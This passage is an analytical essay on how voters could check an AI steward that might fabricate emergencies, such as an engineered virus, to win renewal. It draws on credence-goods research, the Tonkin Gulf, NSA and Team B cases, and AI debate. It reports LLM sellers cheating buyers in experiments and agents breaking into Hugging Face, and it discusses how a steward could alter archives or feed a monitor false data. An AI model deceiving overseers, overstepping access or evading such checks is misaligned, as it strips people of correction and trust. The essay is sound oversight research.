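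*AI Deception* (2023) describes deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than the truth. On this view, a steward that quotes 300 million deaths to win a vote, knowing that people will take it for a likely outcome, is deceiving them even if every sentence it published is true. The steward could still defend itself by saying that each sentence was true, and an advantage of that standard is that outsiders with the data could check it.

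This second standard is better for voters, because even accurate sentences can leave a false impression that leads them to the wrong decision. It is also harder to apply. Some people treat a risk of 1 in 1,000 as zero, and telling them about the 5% risk over 50 years might bring their beliefs closer to the truth. An honest steward could choose the more frightening figure for this reason, but a dishonest steward could also claim to be correcting that mistake.

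Voters can check a steward's consistency more easily than its motives. Suppose the steward states the risk of a lapse over 50 years but states the risk that people will lose control of it over only one year. It can't justify both choices by saying that people ignore small risks, and voters can spot the mismatch without access to the steward's data.

### Looking for a neutral frame

No way of presenting the laboratory hazard is completely neutral. The average of 2,000 deaths a year equates a small chance of a catastrophe with a steady loss of 2,000 lives a year. People can reasonably consider the catastrophe worse, because it might also destroy the institutions they would need to recover. If the steward reported only the median, it would leave out the catastrophe, and reporting only the worst case would leave out every other outcome. Publishing every figure would avoid these omissions, but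 few people would read thousands of pages, and the steward would still decide what went into the summary.

Extra information helps somewhat. In *Large Language Models as Misleading Assistants in Conversation* (Hou, Shi and colleagues, 2024), AI models standing in for human users took a reading test with advice from another model. Deceptive advice reduced their accuracy by up to 23% compared with truthful advice, but showing them more of the original passage partly offset this. Voters would need the equivalent of that passage, which for most claims about a virus is the raw data.

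A more practical approach is to choose the format before anyone knows which figures will favor renewal. The rules could require the steward to report the five-year risk, the median and average death tolls, the toll that only one outbreak in 20 would exceed, and the change since the last vote. The steward would have to give the same figures for a lapse under the agreed handover plan. The format would still reflect somebody's judgment about what matters, but the steward couldn't adjust it to suit each new danger.

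The steward could still adjust the numbers that go into the format. If the rules required the median, it could switch to whichever model gave the highest median. The rules should require it to keep the model it used at the last vote, or to publish the results of both models whenever it switches.

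## Why later experience seldom shows whether the emergency was real

Suppose voters believe the alarm about the engineered virus and renew the steward's mandate. Five years later, nobody has died of it. The steward may have stopped the virus, or there may never have been one. Voters' experience would be the same in both cases, so it doesn't show them which is true.

Bayes' rule shows how little they should learn from this. Say the alarm had left them at 50%, their renewal threshold. If the steward made the virus up, a term without an outbreak was certain. If the virus was real, the chance of such a term is the steward's success rate at stopping real viruses. The rule then reduces to:

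odds after a quiet term = odds before it × steward's success rate

The better the steward is at handling emergencies, the less voters can learn from a quiet term. If voters start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the emergency was real, and the steward always succeeds, a quiet term is equally likely either way, so their estimate stays at 50% however long they wait. If the steward succeeds 95% of the time, a quiet term should lower their estimate to 49%, and if it succeeds half the time, to 33%.

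People would learn much more from an outbreak. Deaths would show that the danger had been real, unless the steward had released the virus itself. So only a failure to protect people would confirm the alarm, and the steward could cite that failure as a reason to be given more power.

Voters could also learn a lot by letting the mandate lapse. Suppose a real virus would get out 80% of the time without the steward. If nothing happens, voters should lower their estimate of the chance that the virus is real from 50% to 17%. But to find this out, they must accept a 40% chance of 300 million deaths, and hardly anyone would do that.

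Voters could instead count alarms over many votes. In the running example, an honest steward raises the alarm before 30% of votes, and one that wins as many renewals as possible raises it before 60%. Over ten votes, the second steward would raise five or more alarms 83% of the time, but the honest one would also do so 15% of the time. This evidence is useful but takes 50 years to collect. Voters would also have to know that real crises occur in 30% of terms, and they may have learned that from the steward.

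This weakens both Goldman's test by track record and a well-known defense of expert authority. As Rost recounts, the philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People needn't understand its reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record, and Rost thinks a radical gap in ability threatens that condition. Averted disasters make a record hard to judge even without such a gap. A human agency that guards against rare attacks can also point to years in which nothing happened.

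### Services that customers cannot judge afterwards

Car owners have the same problem on a smaller scale. If a mechanic replaces the brakes, the car will stop properly afterwards whether or not the old brakes were worn. In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni named such services *credence goods*, because the customer has to take the seller's word that they are needed. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, point out that the customer still worries about this after paying for the repair.

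Sellers can cheat customers through *overtreatment* (an unnecessary remedy, such as new brakes for a sound car), *undertreatment* (a remedy too weak to solve the problem) or *overcharging* (a bill for work the seller didn't do). Renewing the mandate because of a fabricated virus is overtreatment. Customers often notice undertreatment because the car still won't run, and voters would notice if a steward let a real virus spread. Experience therefore makes voters much more likely to punish a steward for doing too little than for doing too much.

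*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2017) describes two conditions that in theory make these markets work. Under *liability*, the seller must provide a good enough remedy. Under *verifiability*, the customer can see what the seller did, for example because the mechanic hands over the old parts.

Neither condition rules out overtreatment. In theory, prices can prevent it. Suppose a small repair costs the mechanic $20 and a large one costs $60. If he charges $30 and $70, he earns $10 either way and has no reason to recommend the wrong one. Similarly, a steward would have to gain nothing by finding a crisis. But as long as an alarm is what wins renewal, a steward that wants to stay in office always gains more by finding one.

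The conditions are also hard to meet. Kerschbamer and Sutter note that a court can't easily tell whether a patient still has a headache, and that a repaired car may break down for unrelated reasons. If a virus spread two years after the mandate lapsed, a court would have to decide whether the steward had failed to remove the danger or the national agencies had mishandled it. No compensation would be adequate for 300 million deaths. Verifiability can also be defeated, since a mechanic can show the customer worn parts from another car, and a steward could hand inspectors a vial of a virus it had made itself.

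In the laboratory, liability works much better than verifiability. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, had 936 people play buyers and sellers. Randomly matched pairs achieved 84% of the possible gains from trade under liability, 16% under verifiability and 18% with neither. Letting sellers build up a reputation made little difference.

To find out why verifiability did so badly, some of the same researchers measured what 128 people wanted as sellers. Fewer than a quarter cared only about their own earnings. Some were generous, which helps explain why markets with no rules did better than theory predicts. Others were spiteful or disliked a buyer getting more than they did, and cheated even when they gained nothing. Setting the right prices controls only the sellers who respond to them. The same problem arises with a steward whose aims are unknown.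 Removing its reward for a false alarm would stop it from lying for that reward, but it could still lie for another.

Competition among sellers didn't protect buyers either. When four sellers competed, trade rose from 45% to 73% of possible cases and prices fell, but undertreatment rose from 53% to 73%. Overall gains were about the same. Buyers could compare prices but not diagnoses, so sellers competed on price.

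### Dentists and taxi drivers

To measure overtreatment in real markets, researchers need to know what treatment a customer needs when the customer doesn't. For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2017), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent one patient, with the same X-ray each time, to 180 randomly chosen Swiss dentists. He had slight decay in the enamel of a tooth, which needed no filling according to Swiss guidelines and four independent dentists. Fifty of the 180 dentists, or 28%, recommended treatment anyway. They proposed between one and six fillings, at an average cost of 535 Swiss francs (about $550), and together they named at least 13 different teeth.

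A real patient who accepted would probably never have found out. His teeth would have felt fine afterwards, just as they had before.

On some visits, the patient mentioned that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website where dentists give diagnoses and wanted to compare the answers. Mentioning this made no significant difference. The dentists may not have taken an online opinion seriously, or they may have sincerely believed that he needed fillings. Either way, the prospect of a second opinion isn't always enough to discipline an expert.

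Money seems to have played a part. For each extra day that patients had to wait for an appointment, a dentist was over one percentage point less likely to recommend unnecessary treatment. But worse dentists may also have fewer patients, in which case short waits would be a sign of poor judgment as well as of a financial motive to overtreat.

Regulations require dentists to display their prices, but 60% of practices didn't. The dentists who displayed them recommended less unnecessary treatment. Gottschalk and colleagues suggest this is because some dentists follow rules and guidelines more than others. If so, patients can learn something about a dentist's honesty from whether the dentist follows a rule they can check. Judging a steward this way would be risky, because a dishonest one that understood the test would follow every rule people could check.

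Taxi rides avoid the problem of sincere misdiagnosis, because a driver who takes a long detour is unlikely to believe that the passenger needs it. In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues studied taxis in Athens. Three passengers at a time took separate taxis for the same trip, a minute or two apart. One just named the destination in Greek. Another also said, in Greek, that he didn't know the city, and the third said the same in English. The researchers recorded the routes with hidden GPS devices and used the recordings to work out the correct fares.

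Taxi drivers in Greece cheated passengers in whichever way they thought the passenger couldn't detect. *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) reports that over 348 rides, drivers took passengers who seemed not to know the city on detours about twice as long as the local passenger's. They overcharged the English speaker on 23% of rides but the Greek speakers on only 6%, because fares are the same all over Greece and drivers could expect any Greek to know them.

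*Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market* (Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2013) describes a second experiment, in which passengers on 256 rides asked for a receipt and half added that their employer would reimburse them. Mentioning reimbursement made overcharging about 13% more likely, presumably because drivers expected these passengers to care less about the bill. Voters in a worldwide election also have little reason to spend weeks checking an alarm, since one vote almost never changes the result.

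Most drivers and most dentists were nevertheless honest, even when they could have cheated safely. This is encouraging, but it doesn't carry over easily to a steward. If 28% of dentists recommend unnecessary fillings, most patients still get good advice, and a suspicious patient can visit another practice. If the world's only steward is dishonest, everyone is misled and has no other steward to consult.

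### Language models as sellers

A few experiments have put AI systems in the seller's position. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), buyers have either a small problem or a big one, with equal probability, and don't know which. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and fixes only small problems. An expensive one costs 6 and fixes either kind. A buyer gains 10 if the treatment works. A buyer who stays out of the market gets 1.6.

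Erlei told Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to earn as much as possible for the human it represented. When it had no liability, the model gave every buyer the cheap treatment and, if the rules allowed, charged them for the expensive one. Only about 30% of human sellers intended to cheat at least one buyer.

With no rules in place, human buyers approached AI sellers 44–50% of the time and human sellers 66% of the time. They were right to be warier of the AI sellers: in groups of four, buyers earned a total of 7.4 with human sellers but at most 3.6 with AI sellers, less than the 6.4 they would have earned by all staying out. Under a liability rule, buyers approached both kinds of seller nearly 80% of the time.

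Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, tested whether experience would help by having GPT-5.1 play all the buyers and sellers for 16 rounds. Sellers with no stated goal undertreated in 87% to nearly 100% of the cases where buyers had a big problem, and sellers told to maximize their own earnings did so almost every time. Buyers learned after each round how much they had earned, so they could often tell that a treatment had failed, but they kept coming back once prices were low enough. These buyers had better feedback than voters would get after an averted disaster, yet they didn't discipline the sellers.

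In some markets buyers could recognize each seller from round to round, which should have helped them avoid sellers who cheated. Recognizing sellers raised buyers' total earnings from $103 to $184 when sellers had no stated goal, but cut them from $160 to $55 when sellers were told to maximize their own earnings. That $55 was about half of what buyers would have earned by staying out of the market.

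The instructions mattered much more than reputation. Telling sellers to care only about fairness, or only about the total earnings of both sides, cut undertreatment to less than 7% in most versions of the market and to 12.5% in the worst. But the sellers told to care about fairness often sold the expensive treatment to buyers who didn't need it, apparently to even out the two sides' earnings. This result is the closest to the case of a well-meaning steward, because a considerate goal increased the kind of mistreatment that customers find hardest to notice.

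These games may exaggerate how dishonest the models are. The instructions called the players "Player A" and "Player B" and told the models to stay in character and find a strategy, so a model might have treated cheating as a legitimate move, like bluffing in poker. The sellers also mostly undertreated because the cheap treatment paid best. A steward that wanted renewal would be tempted to overtreat, but neither experiment offered renewal as a reward.

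Erlei also let human sellers choose a goal for an AI that would act for them. When buyers could see the goal, sellers whose AI looked after both sides won most of the business, and the market did better than one with only humans. When buyers couldn't see it, the improvement disappeared. Buyers could rely on the stated goal because the experimenter guaranteed it was true.

### A naval attack that did not happen

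Legislatures have often had to act on claims that only the executive could check. On August 4, 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, off North Vietnam, reported that torpedo boats were attacking them. North Vietnamese boats had attacked one of the ships two days earlier, which made the new report easy to believe. Within hours the commander on the scene, Captain John Herrick, cabled that freak weather and overeager sonar operators might account for many of the contacts. He suggested a complete evaluation before further action.

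President Johnson ordered air strikes that night. Three days later Congress authorized him to use force in Southeast Asia, with only two senators and no House members voting against it.

The Navy and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, held the evidence. Legislators could question Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, but they voted without seeing the ships' logs or the raw intercepts. Wayne Morse, one of the two senators who voted no, had received a tip from the Pentagon to ask for the logs.

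Correcting the record took decades. Staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee obtained logs and cables, and the committee questioned McNamara about them in February 1968, when the United States had about half a million troops in Vietnam. Congress repealed the authorization in January 1971, but the war continued. In 2001 an NSA historian, Robert Hanyok, concluded in a classified article that there had been no attack on August 4. He found that about 90% of the relevant intercepts had never reached the officials deciding what to do, who saw only those that supported the claim of an attack. The NSA released the article in 2005, 41 years after the event.

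Hanyok thought that analysts had been covering up their own mistake, not carrying out a political plan. A false alarm can therefore start in good faith and become a deception when the people responsible protect themselves. The later course of the war could never have exposed the error, because it didn't depend on whether anyone had fired torpedoes that night.

### Fifty-four plots

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents showing that the agency was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. Officials replied that NSA surveillance had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots. This was a claim about averted disasters, so the public could not test it by looking at what had happened since.

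The agency held the case files, and members of the intelligence committees could see some of the classified material. Two of those members, Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, said that month that they had seen no evidence that the phone records had provided unique value. Secrecy rules kept them from showing the public the basis for that statement.

Under questioning at a Senate hearing in October, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, agreed that the 54 cases were not all plots and that only 13 had any connection to the United States. The figure of 54 also combined cases from two programs, the bulk collection of phone records and the surveillance of foreigners under Section 702.

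In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency whose members had access to classified files, reported on the phone records. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. They had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego man who sent money to a Somali militant group, but he wasn't planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. Six months later, the board reported that Section 702 had been valuable. The single number given to the public had therefore combined an exaggerated claim about the phone records with a fairly good one about Section 702.

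Nobody could know what the suspects would have done without the program, so the board asked whether investigators had learned anything new from the phone records. That was easier to answer because the investigators' files could show what they already knew. The same question would work for a steward that claimed to have stopped 40 attempts to make a virus, provided some other body had been investigating the same people.

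### The bank rescue of 2008

On September 20, 2008, five days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the US Treasury asked Congress for authority to buy $700 billion of mortgage-related assets. The draft bill was three pages long and would have barred any court or agency from reviewing the Treasury's decisions. A Treasury spokeswoman told Forbes that the figure wasn't based on any particular data point and that the department had wanted a really large number.

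Legislators had good reason to be suspicious. Representative Lloyd Doggett, who opposed the bill, said that fear and haste were driving it, as they had driven the Iraq war. On September 29 the House rejected the bill by 228 votes to 205. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell almost 9% that day. On October 3 Congress passed a revised bill that created new oversight bodies and released the money in stages.

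The Treasury and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, knew more than Congress about which banks were close to failing, but they didn't control all the evidence. Anyone could see how much more banks were charging each other for loans, and that investors were pulling money out of funds they had thought safe. Within weeks, economists at the Minneapolis Fed were using public statistics to argue that bank lending hadn't collapsed. Economists at the Boston Fed answered that the totals were misleading, partly because companies were drawing on loans that banks had already promised them.

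The House's refusal was in effect an experiment, and share prices fell within hours, but the reason was unclear. Investors might have expected a collapse, or they might have been counting on a subsidy and had just lost it. The economist John Taylor later argued that the way the government announced its plan had made the panic worse. An official inquiry published the view of Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, that 12 of the 13 most important American financial institutions had been at risk of failing within a week or two. Bernanke was well placed to know, but he had also been among those asking for the money.

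The danger was serious, and Congress would have made it worse if it had learned from Vietnam to reject every urgent claim. But the case for the proposed remedy was weaker, and Congress would have done well to question it. The Treasury had planned to buy mortgage assets, but by mid-October it had decided to buy shares in banks instead, and in November it dropped the original plan.

### Which corrections would still work

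| Route | What it did | What it depends on | Under a steward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | Snowden exposed the phone records program | An insider who sees the evidence and objects | Works only if humans still handle the raw data |
| Another agency's files | Investigators' records let the board test the 54 cases | Somebody else investigating the same people | Fails if the steward does all the investigating |
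| Archive | Hanyok found the missing intercepts | Original records that nobody has altered | Works against later changes if outsiders hold copies, but not against readings invented at the start |
| Official inquiry | The Senate committee obtained logs and cables | Honest documents and people who understand them | The legal power remains, but the steward supplies the documents |
| Market data | Lending rates showed that banks were in trouble | Many people acting on what they know themselves | Works for dangers that already affect daily life |

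The archive revealed what had happened in the Tonkin case because the NSA had kept records that contradicted its own account. Human agencies often keep such records, because destroying every awkward file takes many people, any of whom might talk, and somebody usually misses a copy. An AI steward that ran the whole archive could change every file within hours and without help.

Leaks have a similar weakness. Snowden could leak NSA documents because the agency needed people like him to run its computers. If the steward maintains its own machines, the nearest equivalent to Snowden is a technician who services an air sampler and notices that it was switched off on the day it supposedly detected the virus.

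Market data would help show whether some emergencies were real, but not others. If a disease were already spreading, pharmacies would sell more fever medicine and employers would notice empty desks, whatever the steward reported. A virus still in a freezer affects nobody's business, so prices would reflect only what the steward had announced.

A correction must also come in time to affect a renewal vote. The oversight board's came about seven months after the claim of 54 plots. A delay that long would be too late for a vote three weeks away, but not for the following one. A correction as slow as Hanyok's would arrive after eight more votes.

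Another way to check an alarm is to ask the accused. In 1995 McNamara visited Hanoi and asked Vo Nguyen Giap, North Vietnam's wartime defense minister, about the reported attack of August 4, 1964. Giap said nothing had happened. His word alone proved little, but it came from someone the American government didn't control.

If the steward reports that a small group has engineered a virus, voters could demand that it bring the members before a human court. Real people have employers, landlords and relatives who can say where they were and what they were buying. A steward that had invented the group would have no one to produce unless it framed someone. It would then have to win a case against a defendant with an alibi and a lawyer looking for witnesses, which would be harder than writing a convincing file. A trial might not finish before the vote, but even a first public hearing would show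 that the suspects exist. A trial would not help if the virus were said to be natural, because there would be no suspects.

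## What a second source of information changes

Voters would be in a better position if they could ask someone other than the steward before the vote. A *second source* is an assessor whose data and judgment do not pass through the steward. Suppose a human agency with its own laboratories and investigators detects 80% of grave crises and raises a false alarm in 10% of quiet periods, and its errors are independent of what the steward says.

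When voters could hear only the steward, it could raise false alarms in 43% of quiet periods and still win 60 votes in 100. Now suppose the steward raises the alarm but the agency reports nothing. The agency is silent in 20% of crises and 90% of quiet periods, so its silence is evidence against a crisis, and the steward has to make up for it by raising fewer false alarms. If it still announces every crisis, it can win against the agency's silence only if its false-alarm rate is no more than:

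(30 ÷ 70) × (20 ÷ 90) = 9.5%

Over 100 votes, the steward then raises 30 genuine alarms and about 7 false ones, so it wins about 37 renewals instead of 60, and voters make about 7 mistakes instead of 30. A second agency, equally good and independent of the first, would lower the permitted false-alarm rate to about 2%.

The steward can do slightly better than this simple strategy by using two levels of warning. It raises a full alarm in about 22 of the 30 crises and 5 of the 70 quiet periods. Before all the remaining votes it gives a vague warning, which wins renewal only if the agency also raises the alarm. This gets the steward about 40 renewals, the most it can win. Voters make 13 mistakes, exactly as many as if they ignored the steward and followed the agency, so all their protection comes from the agency.

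The agency also helps if nobody can hold the steward to a reporting policy. Without the agency, voters in that case ignore every alarm and let the mandate lapse in all 30 crises. If they follow the agency, they renew the mandate in 24 of the crises and needlessly in 7 quiet periods. The steward also gains, winning 31 votes instead of none.

An honest steward has even more reason to want the agency. When voters gave it a 50% chance of being honest, its alarm raised their estimate of the probability of a crisis to only 46%, and it lost. If the agency raises the alarm too, their estimate rises to 87%.

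### A second source that repeats the first

An agency that gets all its data from the steward adds no information, just like the health agency that had only read the steward's files. The steward can then return to its old false-alarm rate and its 60 renewals.

The outcome is worse if voters mistakenly think the agency is independent. They would put the chance of a crisis at 77% whenever the agency raised the alarm, even if they ignored what the steward itself said. The steward could win all 100 votes by feeding the agency alarming data before each one.

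A partly independent agency can leave voters no better off than having no agency. Suppose the agency has its own data only half the time and otherwise repeats the steward's conclusion. Voters know this but can't tell when the agency has its own data. Its silence after an alarm is as strong a sign of a quiet period as before, because it can disagree only when it has its own data. Its agreement is a much weaker sign of a crisis, because it is now only 1.6 times as likely in a crisis as in a quiet period, instead of 8 times. The steward could raise false alarms in 70% of quiet periods and win the 54 votes in which the agency agreed. Voters would make 30 mistakes, as many as with no agency.

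### Two kinds of sensor

Missile warning has a similar problem, because a false report could start a nuclear war. In 1980 the American system used satellites to detect the heat of missile engines and ground radars to track the missiles. Using both is called *dual phenomenology*, and it works because something other than a missile seldom looks like one to both a heat sensor and a radar. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) considered it an important cross-check in their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four events led to the next level of alert, and none was an attack.

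One of the four began at 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980. A display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, then more 18 seconds later. Bomber crews started their engines. But its command post also received data directly from the satellites and from one type of radar, and those displays showed no missiles. The missiles appeared only on the feed from NORAD, the US-Canadian command that combined data from all the sensors.

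Investigators eventually found a faulty chip in the equipment that sent out NORAD's messages. It had been replacing zeros with twos, and NORAD had no way to see what it was sending. But within minutes, officers at every command post had concluded that the data were wrong, partly because they could see some sensor data that NORAD hadn't processed. Having two kinds of sensor would have been less useful if the data from both had reached the bomber commanders only through NORAD, as the data from several other radars did. Before the incident, Strategic Air Command's duty officer had to alert the bombers at any sign of an attack. Afterwards, he was told to compare NORAD's report with the direct data first under most conditions.

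NORAD had also reported a mass attack in November 1979, after simulated data got into its computers by accident. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, recounts that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was about to call President Carter when the warning turned out to be false.

Improving one kind of sensor doesn't remove the need for a second kind. Soviet satellites looked at the edge of the Earth because natural phenomena were less likely to resemble missiles there, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, but this new system still produced a false alarm in September 1983. Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3* describes how US Strategic Command uses dual phenomenology, meaning evidence from two different kinds of sensor, to decide how serious a possible launch is.

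Requiring two sensors to agree reduces false alarms, but it also means missing more real attacks. If each sensor detects 80% of attacks and gives false alarms 10% of the time, independently of the other, this rule cuts the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% and the detection rate from 80% to 64%.

A dishonest steward is also harder to guard against than a faulty chip. The chip's fault didn't change the radar readings to match, but a dishonest steward that controlled an air sampler and a blood-testing machine could make their results agree, even though they work in completely different ways. Voters therefore need sensors that the steward can't control, as well as sensors of different kinds.

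### What independence requires

For the engineered virus, independent sensors might include hospital blood tests and city sewage samples, which the agency would collect and test itself. Neither would find a virus still in a freezer. To find it there, the agency would need investigators who could enter a laboratory and take a sample without asking the steward.

An investigation in August 2026 shows how much outsiders can depend on the organization they are examining, even when it cooperates. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigation, which was done for METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and agreed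 with them on seven questions. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. The investigators could request more records and received some, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

To check whether the transcripts were complete, Wijk and colleagues chose 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the messages. This was a good test for accidental gaps but would have been a weaker one for deliberate gaps, because OpenAI had also supplied the messages. Hugging Face provided a more independent check on one detail by reporting when it had cut off the agents' access. The transcripts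 were consistent with that date.

Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyze it. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been running on the same model. They didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had. An agency checking a steward would have the same difficulty on a larger scale. It would need AI to read the evidence, and if that AI came from the steward, the agency's judgment would depend on the steward even if its data came from elsewhere.

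METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. The investigators also knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. A steward's examiners should have a legal right of entry, so that their access doesn't depend on an invitation. They also need a budget that lasts longer than the steward's term and doesn't depend on the steward's advice. Otherwise, legislators could cut them as easily as they could cut human forecasters.

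Speed matters too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. If the steward announces the virus three weeks before the vote, an agency that only then starts negotiating for records will probably not get them in time.

### When rivals bring out the truth

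The agency in the example has no stake in the result. Another approach is to find a second source that does have a stake and let the two sides argue.

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, consider a decision maker who consults two perfectly informed experts, one after the other. If both are biased in the same direction, consulting both is never better than consulting one. If they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, and letting them rebut each other can lead them to reveal everything they know. In this model, voters would learn nothing more from a second AI that was also biased toward renewing the steward's mandate, however good its sensors were, but they would learn more from one biased toward letting the mandate lapse.

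An expert can also be biased about one question and honest about another. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) proves that when the unknown facts have several dimensions, a decision-maker can almost always get two or more experts to reveal everything, even if their interests conflict sharply with the decision-maker's. Suppose voters must decide how much vaccine to buy and how long to extend the steward's mandate. The steward wants a long extension but has no reason to mislead anyone about vaccines. The health agency wants a bigger vaccine budget but doesn't care how long the steward stays. Voters can then ask each one about the question it has no reason to lie about.

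This is an unusually easy case. Normally the two questions are connected, because a virus that calls for a lot of vaccine also strengthens the case for an extension. Voters would then have to find other questions on which each side's interests matched their own. *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015) found that receivers in laboratory games learned more from two senders, but how much more depended partly on how the interests lined up. *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021), which reviews this and related work, reports strong support for Battaglini's theory in simple settings but not in more complicated ones.

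Gentzkow and Kamenica's model covers senders who, like the prosecutor, choose an investigation and can't misreport its result. In 2017 they extended it to several senders acting at once, and found that competition makes more information public under certain conditions. One condition is that each sender can add to what the others have revealed but can't remove any of it. A defense lawyer who can order another forensic test limits what the prosecutor gains from a vague one. The lawyer couldn't do this if the prosecutor owned the only laboratory, and voters facing an epistemic monopoly are in the same position.

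Wu and Ye tested competition with almost the same numbers as the renewal vote. A box held three red balls and seven blue ones, and a receiver had to guess the color of a ball drawn at random. One sender earned money if the receiver guessed red. He could use a detector that always identified the color correctly, one that called a blue ball red 20% of the time, or no detector. In some games, a second sender, who earned money if the receiver guessed blue, then saw the first detector and its result and chose his own detector. In theory, this threat should make the first sender reveal everything.

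Competition helped receivers earn more, but the first sender still used the inaccurate detector more often than any other. The second sender didn't always expose him, and receivers didn't always listen when the second sender did, so on average the first sender earned as much by being vague as by being accurate. Most of the improvement came from the second sender's information rather than from better behavior by the first. Similarly, a rival would probably tell voters things the steward left out, but might not make the steward more honest.

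### Rival AIs

A rival AI might be the only critic able to keep up with a superintelligent steward. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed *debate* as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Two AIs argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. The researchers hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one. The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument, because the debaters can narrow it to a single step the judge can check. If the steward predicts 300 million deaths, its rival might reply that the forecast depends on how many people each patient infects, and that this figure comes from one experiment whose log shows a contaminated sample. The judge can then check that log instead of the whole forecast.

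Experiments give this idea some support. In a 2024 study led by Akbir Khan, language models debated the answers to questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. The debates raised human judges' accuracy from 60% without help to 88%, and AI judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%. Researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Zachary Kenton, found the same year that debate helped weaker AI judges on tasks of this kind, but the results were mixed when the judges could see everything the debaters could.

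In Khan's experiment, however, both debaters had the story, and software marked which of their quotations came from it. Under an epistemic monopoly, the steward would be one of the debaters and would also have produced the evidence being debated. A rival that saw only the steward's log could look for inconsistencies in it, but no judge could tell whether a sample described in the log had ever existed.

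Two AIs may also make the same mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar errors, and so did larger, more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

Suppose a steward acting in good faith sometimes mistakes contamination for a virus, and a rival AI examines samples of its own. The rival confirms 80% of the real crises the steward reports. If it also confirms 10% of the steward's false alarms, its agreement is 8 times as likely when the crisis is real as when it isn't. If it confirms 60% of them, its agreement is only 1.3 times as likely. A rival with different training data and methods from the steward's may therefore be more useful than a more accurate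 one that resembles the steward.

The rival's motives are also a problem. An AI that hopes to take over the mandate would gain from showing that the steward was incompetent, but not from showing that there was no danger. It would do better to agree that the virus was terrifying and claim to be able to stop it. The two AIs would have opposite biases about who should govern, but both would be biased toward exaggerating the danger. By Krishna and Morgan's result, voters would learn no more about the danger from both than from one.

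### The rival that raised the estimate

In 1976 the US government invited outsiders to challenge its intelligence agencies' estimates of Soviet nuclear strength. A presidential advisory board, which thought the agencies had been underestimating the Soviet Union, had proposed the exercise, and George Bush, then director of central intelligence, approved it. Three groups of outside experts, together known as Team B, examined the data that government analysts already had. Two groups dealt with technical questions and one with Soviet objectives.

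The third group concluded that the official estimates had consistently understated the Soviet threat. According to its report, reprinted in part in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (2025), its task was to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious than the agencies believed. The group accused the agencies of relying too much on data from technical sensors and of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. It also warned of a possible threat that would peak between about 1980 and 1983.

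The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reviewed the exercise in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). It found that the choice of members for the group on Soviet objectives had "predetermined" the outcome, and that the agencies had made matters worse by sending fairly junior analysts to debate famous and articulate opponents. The committee didn't try to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union. In a separate statement, Gary Hart, the senator who later investigated the missile warnings, called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker.

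Some of Team B's forecasts were badly wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times opinion piece *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*, the team predicted that the Soviet Union would have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but only 235 were in service that year. The article adds that a 1989 review found that even the CIA's annual estimates had substantially overstated the Soviet threat. If so, officials who split the difference between the two estimates would have ended up further from the truth than if they had relied on the CIA alone.

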